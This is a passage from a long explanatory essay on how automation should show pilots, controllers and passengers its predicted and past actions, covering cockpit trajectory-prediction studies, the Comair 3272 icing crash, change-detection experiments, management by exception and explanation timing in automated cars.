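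The MIT display was a side view of this kind. A solid magenta line showed the vertical path stored in the flight computer, a dashed one showed the altitude the crew had dialled in, and a green line showed where the current settings would take the aircraft. Green circles marked mode changes the crew had programmed. Yellow circles marked changes the automation would make by itself to keep the aircraft from flying too fast or too slowly. A strip along the top showed the current mode and each upcoming mode, with each upcoming mode placed above the point where it would begin.

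In one of Vakil's illustrations, an aircraft is climbing towards 39,000 feet at a rate it can't sustain. The green line bends at a yellow circle 5 nautical miles ahead, where the automation will reduce the climb rate to maintain speed. The line reaches 39,000 feet about 40 miles ahead, much later than planned.

Vakil tested the display with eight airline pilots, who monitored simulated flights flown by a researcher. The pilots faced seven kinds of problem both with and without the display, in different airspace each time so that they wouldn't recognise them. A third of the flights had no problem. To stop the pilots from staring at the instruments, Vakil also had them use a side stick to keep a drifting bar centred. Whenever something seemed wrong, they pressed a button and explained it.

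| Problem | Average difference with the display | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers ask for a climb too steep for the aircraft | Pilots reported it 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| An urgent descent makes the aircraft too fast | 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| The runway's glide-path signal fails | 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| A tailwind pushes the aircraft off its planned descent | 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
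| The autopilot misses its level-off | 45.8 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| The researcher dials in the wrong altitude | 117.1 feet more deviation | Not significant |
| The aircraft suddenly climbs during the approach | 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |

The two largest gains came where pilots would otherwise have had to work out in their heads whether the aircraft could do what controllers had asked. With the display, they could often report the problem before it happened, and some told controllers how far past the waypoint the aircraft would reach its altitude. Pilots tended to use another instrument when it showed the problem directly. They often caught the wrong altitude by watching the researcher dial it in. In the tailwind case, only one pilot appeared to use the projection, and Vakil suspects the others had too little experience with the mode involved.

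The missed level-off resembles the unarmed level-off in the worked example, but Vakil treated it as an equipment failure. The autopilot should have levelled the aircraft off at 11,000 feet and didn't, and the green line showed the continuing descent only after the aircraft had passed that altitude. A projection follows the automation's rules as its designers wrote them, so it can warn about a mode that the crew forgot to arm, but not about one that will fail to engage.

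Vakil concluded that the display did not hamper pilots in any scenario, but eight pilots are too few to establish this, especially as they did worse on average with the display in two of the seven cases. Evidence for a benefit is stronger in the two cases where the display let pilots look furthest ahead. Vakil also found that the combined ratings of how well pilots understood each problem were better with the display, at a confidence level of 90 percent. The pilots thought the display helped them monitor altitude, although the measured deviations showed no clear gain.

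### NASA's five-minute path

NASA later tested a similar green line with crews who did the flying themselves. *Trajectory Prediction and Alerting for Aircraft Mode and Energy State Awareness* (Shish, Kaneshige and colleagues, 2015) described technology that predicts an aircraft's automation settings and its energy, and alerts pilots to problems with either. Energy here means altitude and speed combined. An aircraft nearing the runway has too much energy to lose in the remaining distance if it is high and fast, and little to recover with if it is low and slow.

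*Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies* (Evans, Young and colleagues) reports how pilots rated this technology in the Automation and Information Management Experiment (AIME). From November 2015 to January 2016, 11 two-pilot airline crews made over 220 flights in a NASA simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 787. The scenarios included failed sensors, unexpected winds and late runway changes.

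The team compared the standard cockpit with four additions. Two of these displayed the aircraft's manoeuvring limits and the condition of its data systems. The other two concerned its future:

- **The projection** was a green line that always reached five minutes ahead, on both the map and the side view. Labelled circles marked where the mode would change.
- **Predictive energy alerts** added a cyan circle to the green line where the aircraft would have too much or too little energy. A message also appeared in the cockpit's list of alerts, with a triangle to mark it as a prediction.

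Some crews flew the same scenario twice, once with the standard cockpit and once with an addition. This happened 18 times for the projection and 14 times for the alerts. The table gives the average changes from the standard cockpit for the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and the pilot monitoring, who checks its progress and handles other tasks:

| Pilots' ratings | Projection: pilot flying | Projection: pilot monitoring | Alerts: pilot flying | Alerts: pilot monitoring |
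|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Modestly lower | Very slightly lower | Higher | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Complexity of the automation and information | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |

The alerts seemed to help the pilot monitoring and burden the pilot flying. This makes sense, because someone watching for trouble can use a warning more easily than someone busy steering. But the pattern is tentative, because Evans and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two roles on any set of ratings, although the comparisons involving the alerts came closest to significance.

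The awareness and workload results also overlap. Pilots rated how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had available and how well they understood the situation, each from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

If an alert raises demand from 50 to 65 and changes nothing else, the awareness score falls by 15 points, even though the pilot understands the situation as well as before. The lower score for the pilot flying may therefore partly reflect the extra work of dealing with the alerts.

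On a standard usability questionnaire, both groups of pilots gave the projection the equivalent of an A− and the alerts a C. Pilots complained that the alerts were small, that the label "ENERGY" was unclear and that too many indications were wrong. The alerts were a very early prototype, and NASA had not yet worked out what crews should do when one appeared, so the results are stronger evidence against this version than against predictive alerts in general.

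Etherington and colleagues later tested the projection with ten more crews. They found that it added no workload compared with the standard displays, and pilots considered it no more cluttered. However, many pilots quickly forgot about it when they got busy and went back to using speed brakes. Etherington and colleagues expect training and daily use to help, but they had already briefed the pilots, shown them a video of the arrival and let them practise it. Pilots have the least time to work out the future path themselves when they are busy, so a projection they use only when things are calm loses much of its value.

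### How errors grow with the horizon

NASA's green line stopped at five minutes because predictions become less accurate as forecasts become more uncertain. For a steady error in speed, the calculation is simple:

position error in nautical miles = speed error in knots × minutes ÷ 60

If the software assumes a ground speed that is 10 knots too high, its predicted position will be off by 0.17 nautical miles after one minute, 0.33 after two and 0.83 after five. The position error grows faster if the speed error is also increasing. If the software does not account for a tailwind that strengthens by 2 knots every minute, the predicted position will be off by 0.42 nautical miles after five minutes and 1.67 after ten, so predicting twice as far ahead makes the error four times as large.

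Automation can also correct some errors before they grow. Suppose the aircraft in the first example descends at 1,400 feet per minute instead of 1,500. If the crew hasn't armed the level-off, the aircraft will be 400 feet higher after four minutes than the software predicted. If they have armed it, the software's prediction of 9,000 feet at that time is still right, because the autopilot levels off there at either rate of descent, but the level-off happens about nine seconds late. The uncertainty is then about when the aircraft will reach 9,000 feet, which a designer could show by stretching the mode-change marker along the path. A band that widened above and below the path would suggest a risk that doesn't exist.

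A small prediction error can sometimes change the whole path. In Vakil's tailwind scenario, the autopilot abandoned the planned path once the aircraft's speed was 10 knots away from its target. Suppose the software predicts that the aircraft will be 9 knots too fast, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 knots. The aircraft then has a 37 percent chance of exceeding the limit, in which case it will hold its speed and cross the next waypoint too high. Otherwise it will stay on the path and cross at the right altitude. A line halfway between these two paths would show one that the aircraft will almost certainly not fly. A better display draws the likelier path as a solid line and the other as a dashed branch, with a label at the fork such as "if more than 10 knots fast".

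What happens next can also depend on what the crew does. Van Geel, Borst and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, tested a display of the speeds and climb rates that an aircraft can sustain. A solid outline shows the limits with the current flaps and landing gear, and dashed outlines show what the limits would become if the pilot extended either. The pilot can therefore see the effect of a change before making it, which a projection that assumes no further input cannot show.

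Sixteen pilots flew approaches with this display and with a plainer one. Each pilot had one failure with each display, in which either the landing gear failed to retract or the flaps stuck. Pilots identified 12 of 16 failures with the new display and 8 of 16 with the plainer one, but these numbers are too small to confirm a difference. The researchers found no difference in workload. With the new display, pilots spent less time below the recommended minimum speed but followed their target speeds less accurately, apparently because they kept an extra margin above the minimum.

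The solid outline responded to sensors on the flaps and gear, not to the position of the pilot's levers. One pilot said that after a few flights you know how the outline should move, so when it doesn't move that way, you start looking for the reason. A display based on sensors can therefore reveal some of the equipment failures that Vakil's projection could not predict, but only after they happen.

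### How reliable a prediction has to be

Designers can't choose a prediction horizon or the width of an uncertainty band without knowing how often their software is wrong. *CASPEr* (Torres-Pomales, 2019) sets out an approach to characterising the performance of onboard predictions of energy and automation modes. An analyst can save each prediction and compare it with what the aircraft did one, two and five minutes later, but the prediction assumes that the crew will do nothing more. If a pilot sees from the prediction that the aircraft will be too fast and slows it down, the resulting mismatch should not count as an error, because the prediction helped the pilot correct the speed.

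Alerts need to be more accurate than lines because the problems they predict are rare. Suppose 1 approach in 100 will end up with too much energy, and the software predicts 90 percent of these cases but gives a false alert on 5 percent of the other approaches. In 1,000 approaches, it gives 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly five alerts in six are false. Lengthening the horizon usually makes this worse, since the software has to predict from poorer information. A slightly inaccurate line causes less trouble because the crew can watch it shift and settle as the aircraft gets closer. Vakil points out that pilots already use an arc on the map that shows where the aircraft will reach its selected altitude. They know the arc moves and allow for it.

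Predicting another aircraft's path is harder still, because its crew can change its settings without telling anyone nearby. *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* compared traffic displays with 18 pilots in a simulator. The plainest display predicted only the pilot's own path, and another also predicted the path of an intruding aircraft. The extra prediction made no difference to performance on a monitoring task, which the researchers used to estimate how long pilots spent looking down. *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000) also had pilots use predictions of both paths to avoid an intruder, and studied how this related to their visual attention. Reliability matters because a pilot who has seen the predicted line fail has to keep checking it against the intruder's actual position.

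### Showing what other aircraft intend to do

A cockpit display could predict the paths of other aircraft with fewer assumptions if those aircraft transmitted their automation settings. *Experimental Studies of Intent Information on Cockpit Traffic Displays* (Barhydt and Hansman, 1997) tested how much of this information pilots can use. Eight airline pilots flew simulated conflicts with four displays. The simplest resembled the standard collision-avoidance display, which shows where other aircraft are and whether they are climbing or descending. A second added their current heading, and a third added the heading and altitude their crews had selected. The most detailed showed their entire stored route.

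Pilots manoeuvred earlier with all three richer displays than with the standard one. They also came too close to other aircraft less often, although this difference was not statistically significant across all the scenarios. The richer displays included a side view and a coloured band that marked where a conflict would occur, so this experiment can't separate the value of knowing the other crew's intentions from the value of the warning.

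The full route gave the earliest warning, by an average of 72 seconds, but 63 percent of pilots found that display too cluttered. Only 13 percent found the display of the selected heading and altitude too cluttered. Pilots preferred it overall and used it about as successfully as the full route. Information about the next target seems to have given them most of what they needed.

A second experiment, with eight other pilots, tested the two kinds of help separately and together. The pilots used either the standard display or the one with the selected heading and altitude. Each display came without a warning band, with one that covered the next two minutes, or with one that covered more time than any scenario lasted. Every other combination led to significantly fewer violations than the standard display without a band. When a two-minute warning appeared, pilots with the standard display took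 42 seconds to manoeuvre, while those who could also see the other crew's selections took 14. Barhydt and Hansman suggest that the selections reassured pilots that the warning was right.

Warning pilots more than two minutes ahead did not reduce violations any further in these scenarios. Pilots waited much longer before acting on these early warnings, and Barhydt and Hansman think they waited deliberately because the warnings seemed too early. Pilots have some reason to wait, because prediction errors grow with time. If two aircraft fly towards each other and the software overestimates both speeds by 10 knots, its estimate of the distance between them will be off by 1.67 nautical miles after five minutes. The pilots in these experiments had to stay only 2 nautical miles apart, so many conflicts predicted that early might never happen. At two minutes the error is 0.67 nautical miles, and the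 pilot still has time to turn.

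## Showing what the automation has already done

People use the current state to predict what will happen next, but a display that shows only that state can leave out much of what they need. Suppose an autopilot is holding the control wheel 10 degrees to the right. If the wheel has been there for an hour, the aircraft is probably just slightly out of balance. If it was centred six seconds ago, something is going wrong quickly. A gauge that shows only the wheel's current position looks the same in both cases.

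A history of the automation's actions also shows which options it has used up. A cooling system that has switched to its backup pump may still hold the right temperature, but it has no other backup if that pump stops.

### Ice on Comair flight 3272

Wing icing can go unnoticed while an autopilot is flying, much like the imbalances in Norman's flight cases. On 9 January 1997 an Embraer EMB-120, a twin-propeller airliner, was approaching Detroit on autopilot when it rolled over and crashed, killing all 29 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that thin, rough ice had probably built up on the wings during the descent from 7,000 to 4,000 feet, and that the pilots might not have been able to see it.

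The ice began to degrade the aircraft's performance four and a half to five minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The control wheel gave a clue only in the last 15 seconds. The aircraft was turning left, the turn became too steep, and the autopilot moved the wheel to the right to resist:

| Seconds before the autopilot disconnected | Bank to the left | Control wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 23° | Starts moving right |
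| 8 | About 30° | Up to 10° right |
| 0 | 45° | 18° right |

When the autopilot disconnected, this resistance disappeared. In less than two seconds the wheel swung to 19 degrees left and the aircraft rolled to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The handover message was three chimes and the word "autopilot".

A trend line of the bank angle would have helped only a little. Eight seconds before the aircraft reached 45 degrees of bank, it was at 30 degrees and had rolled 7 degrees in the previous six seconds. A straight trend line would have shown 13 seconds left instead of eight, because the roll was accelerating.

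The NTSB recommended a warning for when an aircraft banks more steeply than its autopilot would normally command. On this flight, it would have sounded just over eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected. That might have been enough time, since simulator tests indicated that the pilots could have kept control almost until the end by reducing the angle at which the wings met the air. The NTSB also wanted pilots to fly by hand in icing conditions, where they would feel the extra force on the wheel. But it found that the autopilot had worked as designed, and mainly blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for inadequate rules on icing.

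A record of the aircraft's performance could have given minutes of notice. Investigators compared the recorded flight with a simulation of the same aircraft without ice, and had to add more and more drag to make the two match. A cockpit display could make this comparison continuously. Here is a sketch for a made-up flight, where the stall speed is the speed below which the wings no longer produce enough lift:

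| Minutes since ice began to form | Drag above that of a clean aircraft | Airspeed | Estimated stall speed | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 190 knots | 115 knots | 75 knots |
| 1 | 8% | 180 knots | 122 knots | 58 knots |
| 2 | 16% | 170 knots | 129 knots | 41 knots |
| 3 | 24% | 160 knots | 136 knots | 24 knots |

The margin is shrinking by 17 knots a minute and will run out in about 85 seconds at that rate. Ten of those 17 knots come from the crew slowing down, and the other 7 come from the ice. If the crew stay at 160 knots, the margin will last almost three and a half minutes. If controllers ask them to slow to 150 over the next minute, the crew can see that this would leave a margin of only 7 knots, and can refuse.

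The Comair crew had no such breakdown. According to FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, the airline's manual described an airspeed loss of 10 to 15 knots as a good sign of ice when the wing was hard to see. But controllers had told the crew to slow to 190 knots, then 170, then 150, so the pilots expected the airspeed to fall.

The display would be hard to build. The investigators found the comparison difficult while the aircraft was changing speed, power and heading, which is most of the time during an approach. The stall speed would be even harder to estimate, because a thin, rough layer of ice with a small ridge can cause a stall earlier than a much thicker piece. The crew would so need to see a range of possible margins, and might have to act on the worst one.

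A stall warning that doesn't account for ice is worse, though. The EMB-120's warning was set for clean wings, which would stall at an angle of 18 degrees to the air, and it activated at 10 degrees. In tests, the same type of wing section with rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5 or 6 degrees. The Comair aircraft was already out of control when the warning came.

*Icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009), from the aviation trade publication AIN, reports that some pilots at the airline had taken to resting a leg against the trim wheel to feel the autopilot moving it to raise the nose. Investigators discovered this habit after a 2001 incident in which the autopilot of another Comair EMB-120 kept trimming nose-up as the aircraft slowed, then suddenly disconnected. The aircraft descended from 17,000 to 10,000 feet before the pilots regained control. With a leg against the wheel, pilots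 can feel it moving, but they can't easily judge how far it has turned in five minutes or how much travel is left.

Designers can also make the automation hand over control earlier. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that the FAA required this on another aircraft, the Mitsubishi MU-2. Its autopilot has to disconnect before it reaches full nose-up trim, so that the pilot takes over before a stall. This preserves some margin, but the pilot still has to work out what used up the rest.

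### What each form of record is good for

Trend lines suit icing because it develops gradually. Other forms of record would give the crew of the made-up flight different information after three minutes. The reading times are rough estimates:

| Form | What the crew could infer | What they could miss | Time to take in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | The margin is shrinking steadily and will soon run out | Why it is shrinking | One or two seconds |
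| Event list | Controllers asked for three speed reductions, and when | The ice, which never caused a distinct event | A few seconds |
| Change summary | Airspeed is down 30 knots and stall speed is up 21 | Whether the changes were steady or sudden, and anything that changed and changed back | A few seconds |
| Replay at 20 times normal speed | The order of events and how the aircraft moved | Anything they don't happen to look at | Nine seconds, plus time to search |
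| Spoken handover briefing | What the last person was worried about, and why | Anything that person didn't notice | Eight seconds for 20 words |

An event list can include a slow change only if someone has chosen a threshold for it. For example, the list could add an entry each time the margin falls by 20 knots. These entries would still be less informative than the line, because the crew would have to compare their times to work out the rate.

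In a spoken briefing, the listener can ask questions, and the speaker can point out something that no designer thought to record. But the briefing depends on what the speaker knows. On the Comair flight, a little over two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the captain finished a radio call with the airline's staff on the ground, and the first officer reported that nothing had changed in the meantime. The first officer probably meant that controllers had given no new instructions, but by then the ice had been degrading the aircraft's performance for at least two minutes.

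Speech is also too slow for a sudden handover. At 150 words a minute, the briefing "Rolling left, wheel 18 degrees right and increasing" takes more than three seconds, but the Comair aircraft was nearly upside down in two seconds. The automation has to give the briefing while it still has control, or the person has to know most of the contents already.

### Experiments on catching up after an interruption

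People who return to a changing situation have to find out what they missed. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared ways to help them. The 35 participants watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval map and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft speeding up or turning towards their ship. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

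Each participant had one of five displays:

- the map alone
- the map with a button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed
- the same replay, with red triangles marking aircraft as they changed
- the map with red triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change
- the map with a list giving the time, aircraft and nature of each significant change

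People with the list missed none of the changes that had happened during an interruption, and took an average of 10 seconds to report one. Those with the map alone took 23 seconds, and those with the basic replay took 32 seconds and reported only about half of the changes. Those with the lasting triangles missed few changes but made the most errors, because a triangle showed which aircraft had changed but not how, and participants often guessed.

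The replay was slow partly because it put the viewer further behind. A two-minute interruption takes six seconds to replay, but someone who presses the button again five minutes after the interruption began has to watch for 15 seconds without seeing the live map. Participants still used the basic replay more than 30 times per session, and as often in the last session as in the first, so its popularity was a poor guide to its value.

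The list's advantage is convincing for this task, but the task suited the list unusually well. Participants had to report which aircraft had changed and how, which was exactly the information the list contained. The software also detected every significant change correctly. The experiment did not test whether people with the list understood the situation better or made better decisions.

In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) gave people more to do. The 51 students in their study defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, judging how soon hostile ones would arrive and firing missiles at them. The students also had to notice when an aircraft became hostile, and about half had a change list modelled on the earlier one.

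This time the list did not help. Students with the list missed 14.9 percent of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2 percent, a difference that was not significant. The group with the list rated their mental load higher (7.2 out of 10 against 6.3) and let significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship. They spent only 2.4 percent of the time looking at the list, yet they more often looked at a changed aircraft, or its entry in the list, without registering the change.

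The list recorded trivial changes as well as critical ones, and only 8 of the 33 changes in each four-minute scenario were critical. This may have made the list less useful, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same list helped 39 other students in a second experiment. They used the same simulation, but their only task was to detect critical changes. With the list, they missed fewer changes, responded faster and felt less mental load. People who had other tasks to do apparently had too little attention left to use it.

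Neither experiment by Vallières and colleagues included interruptions, so their results don't contradict the 2005 finding about catching up. But they do indicate that leaving the same list on screen all the time is risky. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) suggests that the best format depends on what the person is doing. Someone who has just returned may benefit from seeing new changes directly on the map, since catching up is their main task. Someone who is monitoring live events may do better with a list at the edge of the screen that marks a change on the map only when they select it.

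### How a record can mislead

The simplest record is a complete log, but important entries are hard to find in it. In the ship simulation, something changed about every seven seconds, and three in four changes didn't matter. An industrial controller or an AI agent can produce entries much faster.

Filtering the log solves this problem only if the designer knows in advance which changes matter. Comair's manual advised pilots to wait for a quarter to half an inch of ice before inflating the rubber boots that break it off the wings. The ice on flight 3272 was probably no more than a quarter of an inch thick over most of the affected area, so the crew saw nothing worth mentioning. A summary that reported only ice at least half an inch thick would have omitted it and looked reassuring. Designers can reduce this risk by listing what the filter excludes and keeping the full log one click away.

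A record can also be complete and accurate but describe a machine that no longer exists. Suppose the hospital cart has met a blocked corridor 300 times and has always waited. If the occasions are independent and similar, the nurses can be 95 percent confident that it does something else less than 1 percent of the time. Then the maker updates the software. If the cart waits on the next ten occasions, a record that combines old and new shows 310 successes out of 310, but only the last ten are certain to describe the new software. After n occasions without an exception, the highest exception rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is:

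1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten occasions this is about 26 percent. The cart's record should therefore mark the update and start a new count, unless the maker can show that the update did not change the rules for blocked corridors or any of their inputs.

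## Deciding when to tell people about a coming action

Notice of a coming action loses most of its value once the action begins, whereas a record of past events can wait until somebody needs it. Notice can also come too early, when people have no use for it yet and may forget it before it matters. Some designers avoid the problem through management by exception, in which the automation alerts people only when something is wrong.

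### The case for staying quiet

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces management by exception back to engineers who wrote about management in the 1880s. In 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended that managers receive only condensed reports. An assistant would first go through these and point out unusually good or bad results. The manager could then take in the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy.

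Computers later took over the assistant's job. Earl Wiener, who had listened to pilots' questions about glass cockpits, summarised the principle in 1988: while work is going well, nobody should disturb the people in charge or "clutter their world" with news that everything is normal.

The argument is strongest when one person supervises many things at once. In the 1990s, air traffic planners wanted to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, an idea called free flight. If controllers had to attend to every aircraft, their attention would limit how many could fly. Thirty aircraft that each reported for ten seconds every five minutes would take up all of one controller's time, even if nothing was wrong. The planners therefore wanted controllers to step in only in exceptional cases.

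In Taylor's version, though, managers received more than exceptions. The condensed reports covered every part of the business and compared it with past results, so the manager regularly saw what normal operation looked like. A controller who hears only about exceptions has to work that out after the trouble starts.

### A radio failure under the proposed rules

Before anyone had built the system, Dekker and Woods studied what this job would be like. They brought together four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows an airline's flights from the ground. The participants learned the proposed rules from mock pages of future handbooks. They then gathered around a still picture of a future radar screen and tried to resolve a series of incidents, with no time limit.

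In the incident that Dekker and Woods describe in detail, two streams of traffic cross. One aircraft reports that it is starting a climb, and then its radio and altitude reporting fail. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could already be at 37,000. Participants also disagreed about where it would go. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, and another expected it to circle near its destination until its planned arrival time. The flight plan ended at the airline's home base, but the pilot doubted that most crews would continue there.

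The controllers considered four ways to intervene, each less forceful than the one before, and found a problem with all of them:

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | It would be a "mad scramble", and five miles might be twice the distance needed |
| Leave the pilots in control but have them announce every manoeuvre beforehand | A controller busy with the emergency couldn't listen to them all |
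| Take control of only the aircraft at the front | Nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do, and the controller might steer some of them together |
| Warn the incoming pilots about the silent aircraft | Nobody knew what it was going to do |

In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything. Another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays, although the failure might have affected the equipment those displays rely on.

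Dekker and Woods say controllers are in a double bind. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, and so has to restrict many. This slows traffic and adds work, and pilots who see nothing wrong may object. A controller who waits will know which aircraft to move, but by then the situation may be worse and there may be time to instruct only a few. Those few will also share the airspace with aircraft that are still choosing their own paths.

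Experience may not teach controllers when to step in. After a close call, they tend to step in earlier. But when they do, no one can see whether the problem would have happened, so stepping in early starts to look unnecessary, and controllers may gradually go back to waiting.

Dekker and Woods studied six people using still pictures, so their results can't show how often controllers would face this dilemma, or how badly they would handle it after a year in the job. They argue that training could not remove the dilemma, but they did not test this. Their reasoning doesn't depend on the number of participants. A supervisor has fewer options left the longer they wait for evidence, and one who starts with no picture of the situation needs more time to gather it. Supervisors at a Dutch steel mill had a similar problem in the 1970s. They often let faults grow because they could see little of what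 the automatic process was doing and weren't sure how their own actions would interfere with its corrections.

### Why a fixed threshold comes too early or too late

Planners hoped that software would tell air traffic controllers when to step in, for instance when two aircraft came within a set distance. Dekker and Woods reply that this gives the decision to a machine that lacks the controller's knowledge. They distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, where the people or machines in charge are not coping with the anomaly. A computer can detect that two aircraft are converging, but it has much more trouble judging whether the pilots are handling the conflict. A sensitive alarm will therefore often interrupt the controller about conflicts that the pilots are already resolving.

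Problems also develop at different speeds. Suppose an autopilot like the one on Norman's 747 has an alarm that sounds when it has used 80 percent of its available correction:

| What the correction does next | Time from the alarm to the limit |
|---|---|
| Rises by 2 percentage points a minute | 10 minutes |
| Rises by 20 points a minute | 1 minute |
| Rises by 2 points a second | 10 seconds |
| Levels off at 85 percent | It never gets there |

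No other percentage would suit all four cases either. A designer can do better by starting from the time the crew needs to notice the message, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus the time the aircraft takes to respond. The warning is useful if this total is less than the time left.

Suppose the average crew needs 5 seconds to notice, 20 to understand, 10 to decide and 15 to act, or 50 seconds in total. The one-minute warning then leaves 10 seconds to spare, and the ten-second warning is useless. But a designer who allows only 50 seconds will fail about half of all crews. If the four times follow bell curves with standard deviations of 2, 10, 5 and 4 seconds, and a crew that is slow at one stage is no more likely to be slow at the next, the standard deviation of the total is:

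√(2² + 10² + 5² + 4²) ≈ 12 seconds

In that case, 95 percent of crews will finish within 70 seconds. If the same crews are slow at every stage, the standard deviations add up to 21 seconds, and the designer has to allow about 85 seconds. Tired or confused crews are probably slow throughout, so 85 seconds is the safer figure.

The alarm should therefore sound when the autopilot is 85 seconds from its limit. If the autopilot's correction grows by 2 percentage points a minute, the alarm should sound at about 97 percent of the limit. At 20 points a minute, it should sound at about 72 percent. At 2 points a second, the autopilot would go through its entire range in 50 seconds, so no alarm could be early enough. The designer would then have to slow the problem down or have the equipment deal with it.

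An alarm based on time left has its own weaknesses. It relies on a projection, which becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends, and a gust that briefly raises the rate of correction could set it off. It also goes off at the last useful moment to alert the crew, which is rarely the best one. Dekker and Woods want the machine to show continuously how much effort it needs to stay on target, so the supervisor can investigate before the problem becomes urgent. A crew that has been watching the correction grow has already noticed and understood the problem, which in the example cuts the average time they need from 50 seconds to 25.

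### Before or after the car acts

The passenger of a fully automated car has less to do than an air traffic controller and may never need to intervene, but advance notice can still keep a sudden lane change from being alarming. In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested whether the timing of that notice matters. Thirty-two people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated, fully automated car. Three times per drive, the car did something unexpected but reasonable, such as stopping for a police vehicle.

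On one drive the car gave no explanation. On another, a recorded voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the explanation came within a second after the action. On the remaining drive, the car explained what it proposed to do and then asked for permission.

Participants rated their trust in the car highest when it explained its actions beforehand, significantly higher than in each of the other three drives. When the researchers averaged the ratings for the drives with explanations before and after the action, the result did not differ significantly from the ratings for the silent car. *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018) had reported preliminary results from eight people, with the same pattern for trust but no significant differences.

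The case for explaining actions beforehand is weaker than these results suggest, because the events differed between the two timings. When the car explained its actions beforehand, it slowed for a large vehicle, rerouted around traffic and stopped for the police. When it explained them afterwards, it changed lanes for a police vehicle on the shoulder and for a truck that had stopped abruptly, and rerouted around a hazard. The researchers balanced the general types of event, but some of the difference in trust may have come from what the car did. A better experiment would have used the same events with both timings and varied which timing went with each event across participants.

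Du and colleagues also found no significant effect on anxiety or mental workload. The average workload was only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, which left little room for an explanation to reduce it. The researchers did not measure whether participants could predict the car's next action. Trust is a poor substitute for that measure, since people can trust a car without knowing what it will do.

Having the car ask for permission had mixed results. When participants ranked the four drives by trust, they put the one where the car asked permission about level with the one where it explained itself first, and above the other two. But they gave it lower ratings for trust and considered the car less intelligent. Du and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the question as a sign that the car couldn't decide for itself, or found it tiring to keep judging the situation. Designers of AI agents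 also have to decide whether an agent should ask for approval before it acts.

Earlier experiments fit the idea that timing matters. Du and colleagues cite three in which advance explanations improved people's attitudes to the car. In a fourth, drivers heard the reason only after the car had asked them to take over, and the explanation did not significantly increase their trust, although they felt they understood the system better. In one of the first three, advance explanations also reduced anxiety. The drivers in that experiment were still partly in control, so unexplained braking may have bothered them more than it would bother a passenger.

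To explain an action seven seconds in advance, a car travelling at 30 metres per second has to detect the reason for it at least 210 metres ahead. This is easy in a simulator, because the researchers know when the truck will stop. Lionel Robert, who worked on both studies, told the University of Michigan that advance explanations in real cars will depend on better information about roads and traffic. Sudden hazards will often leave no time for an explanation beforehand.

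### Saying what the car will do, or why

A short warning has room for only a few words, and designers have to choose them. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested the choice with 64 students who drove a simulated car for about half an hour. The students did the steering, but the car braked by itself when something suddenly blocked the road. Each student heard one of three messages, about a second apart from the braking, or no message at all:

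- **What:** "Car is braking."
- **Why:** "Obstacle ahead."
- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.8 times. Those who heard what the car was doing and why did so an average of 1.1 times, the fewest of the four groups. But they also felt worst about the drive, reporting more anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Students were more accepting of the car when the message included the reason.

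Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" implied that the car was in charge, so drivers became passive and paid less attention even to the steering. They think the longer message gave drivers too much to take in at once. That would explain why drivers found it unpleasant, but not why those drivers stayed on the road best. A designer who relied on customer ratings would probably drop the longer message, even though the drivers who received it drove most safely.

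The driving result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count showed a significant effect. It was significant at the 1 percent level, but with six independent measures, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is about 6 percent. One second is also too short for a driver to notice a message, understand it, decide and act before the car brakes. If the messages did help, it was probably by changing how drivers understood their own role.

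### What notice the rules require

Regulators can't leave lead time to each driver's preference. UN Regulation No. 171, which 61 countries and other parties apply, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The original version describes three ways to begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change: the driver commands it, the driver confirms a proposal from the system, or the system starts it after giving the driver "sufficient notice to react". Where possible, the system must give this notice at least three seconds before the manoeuvre.

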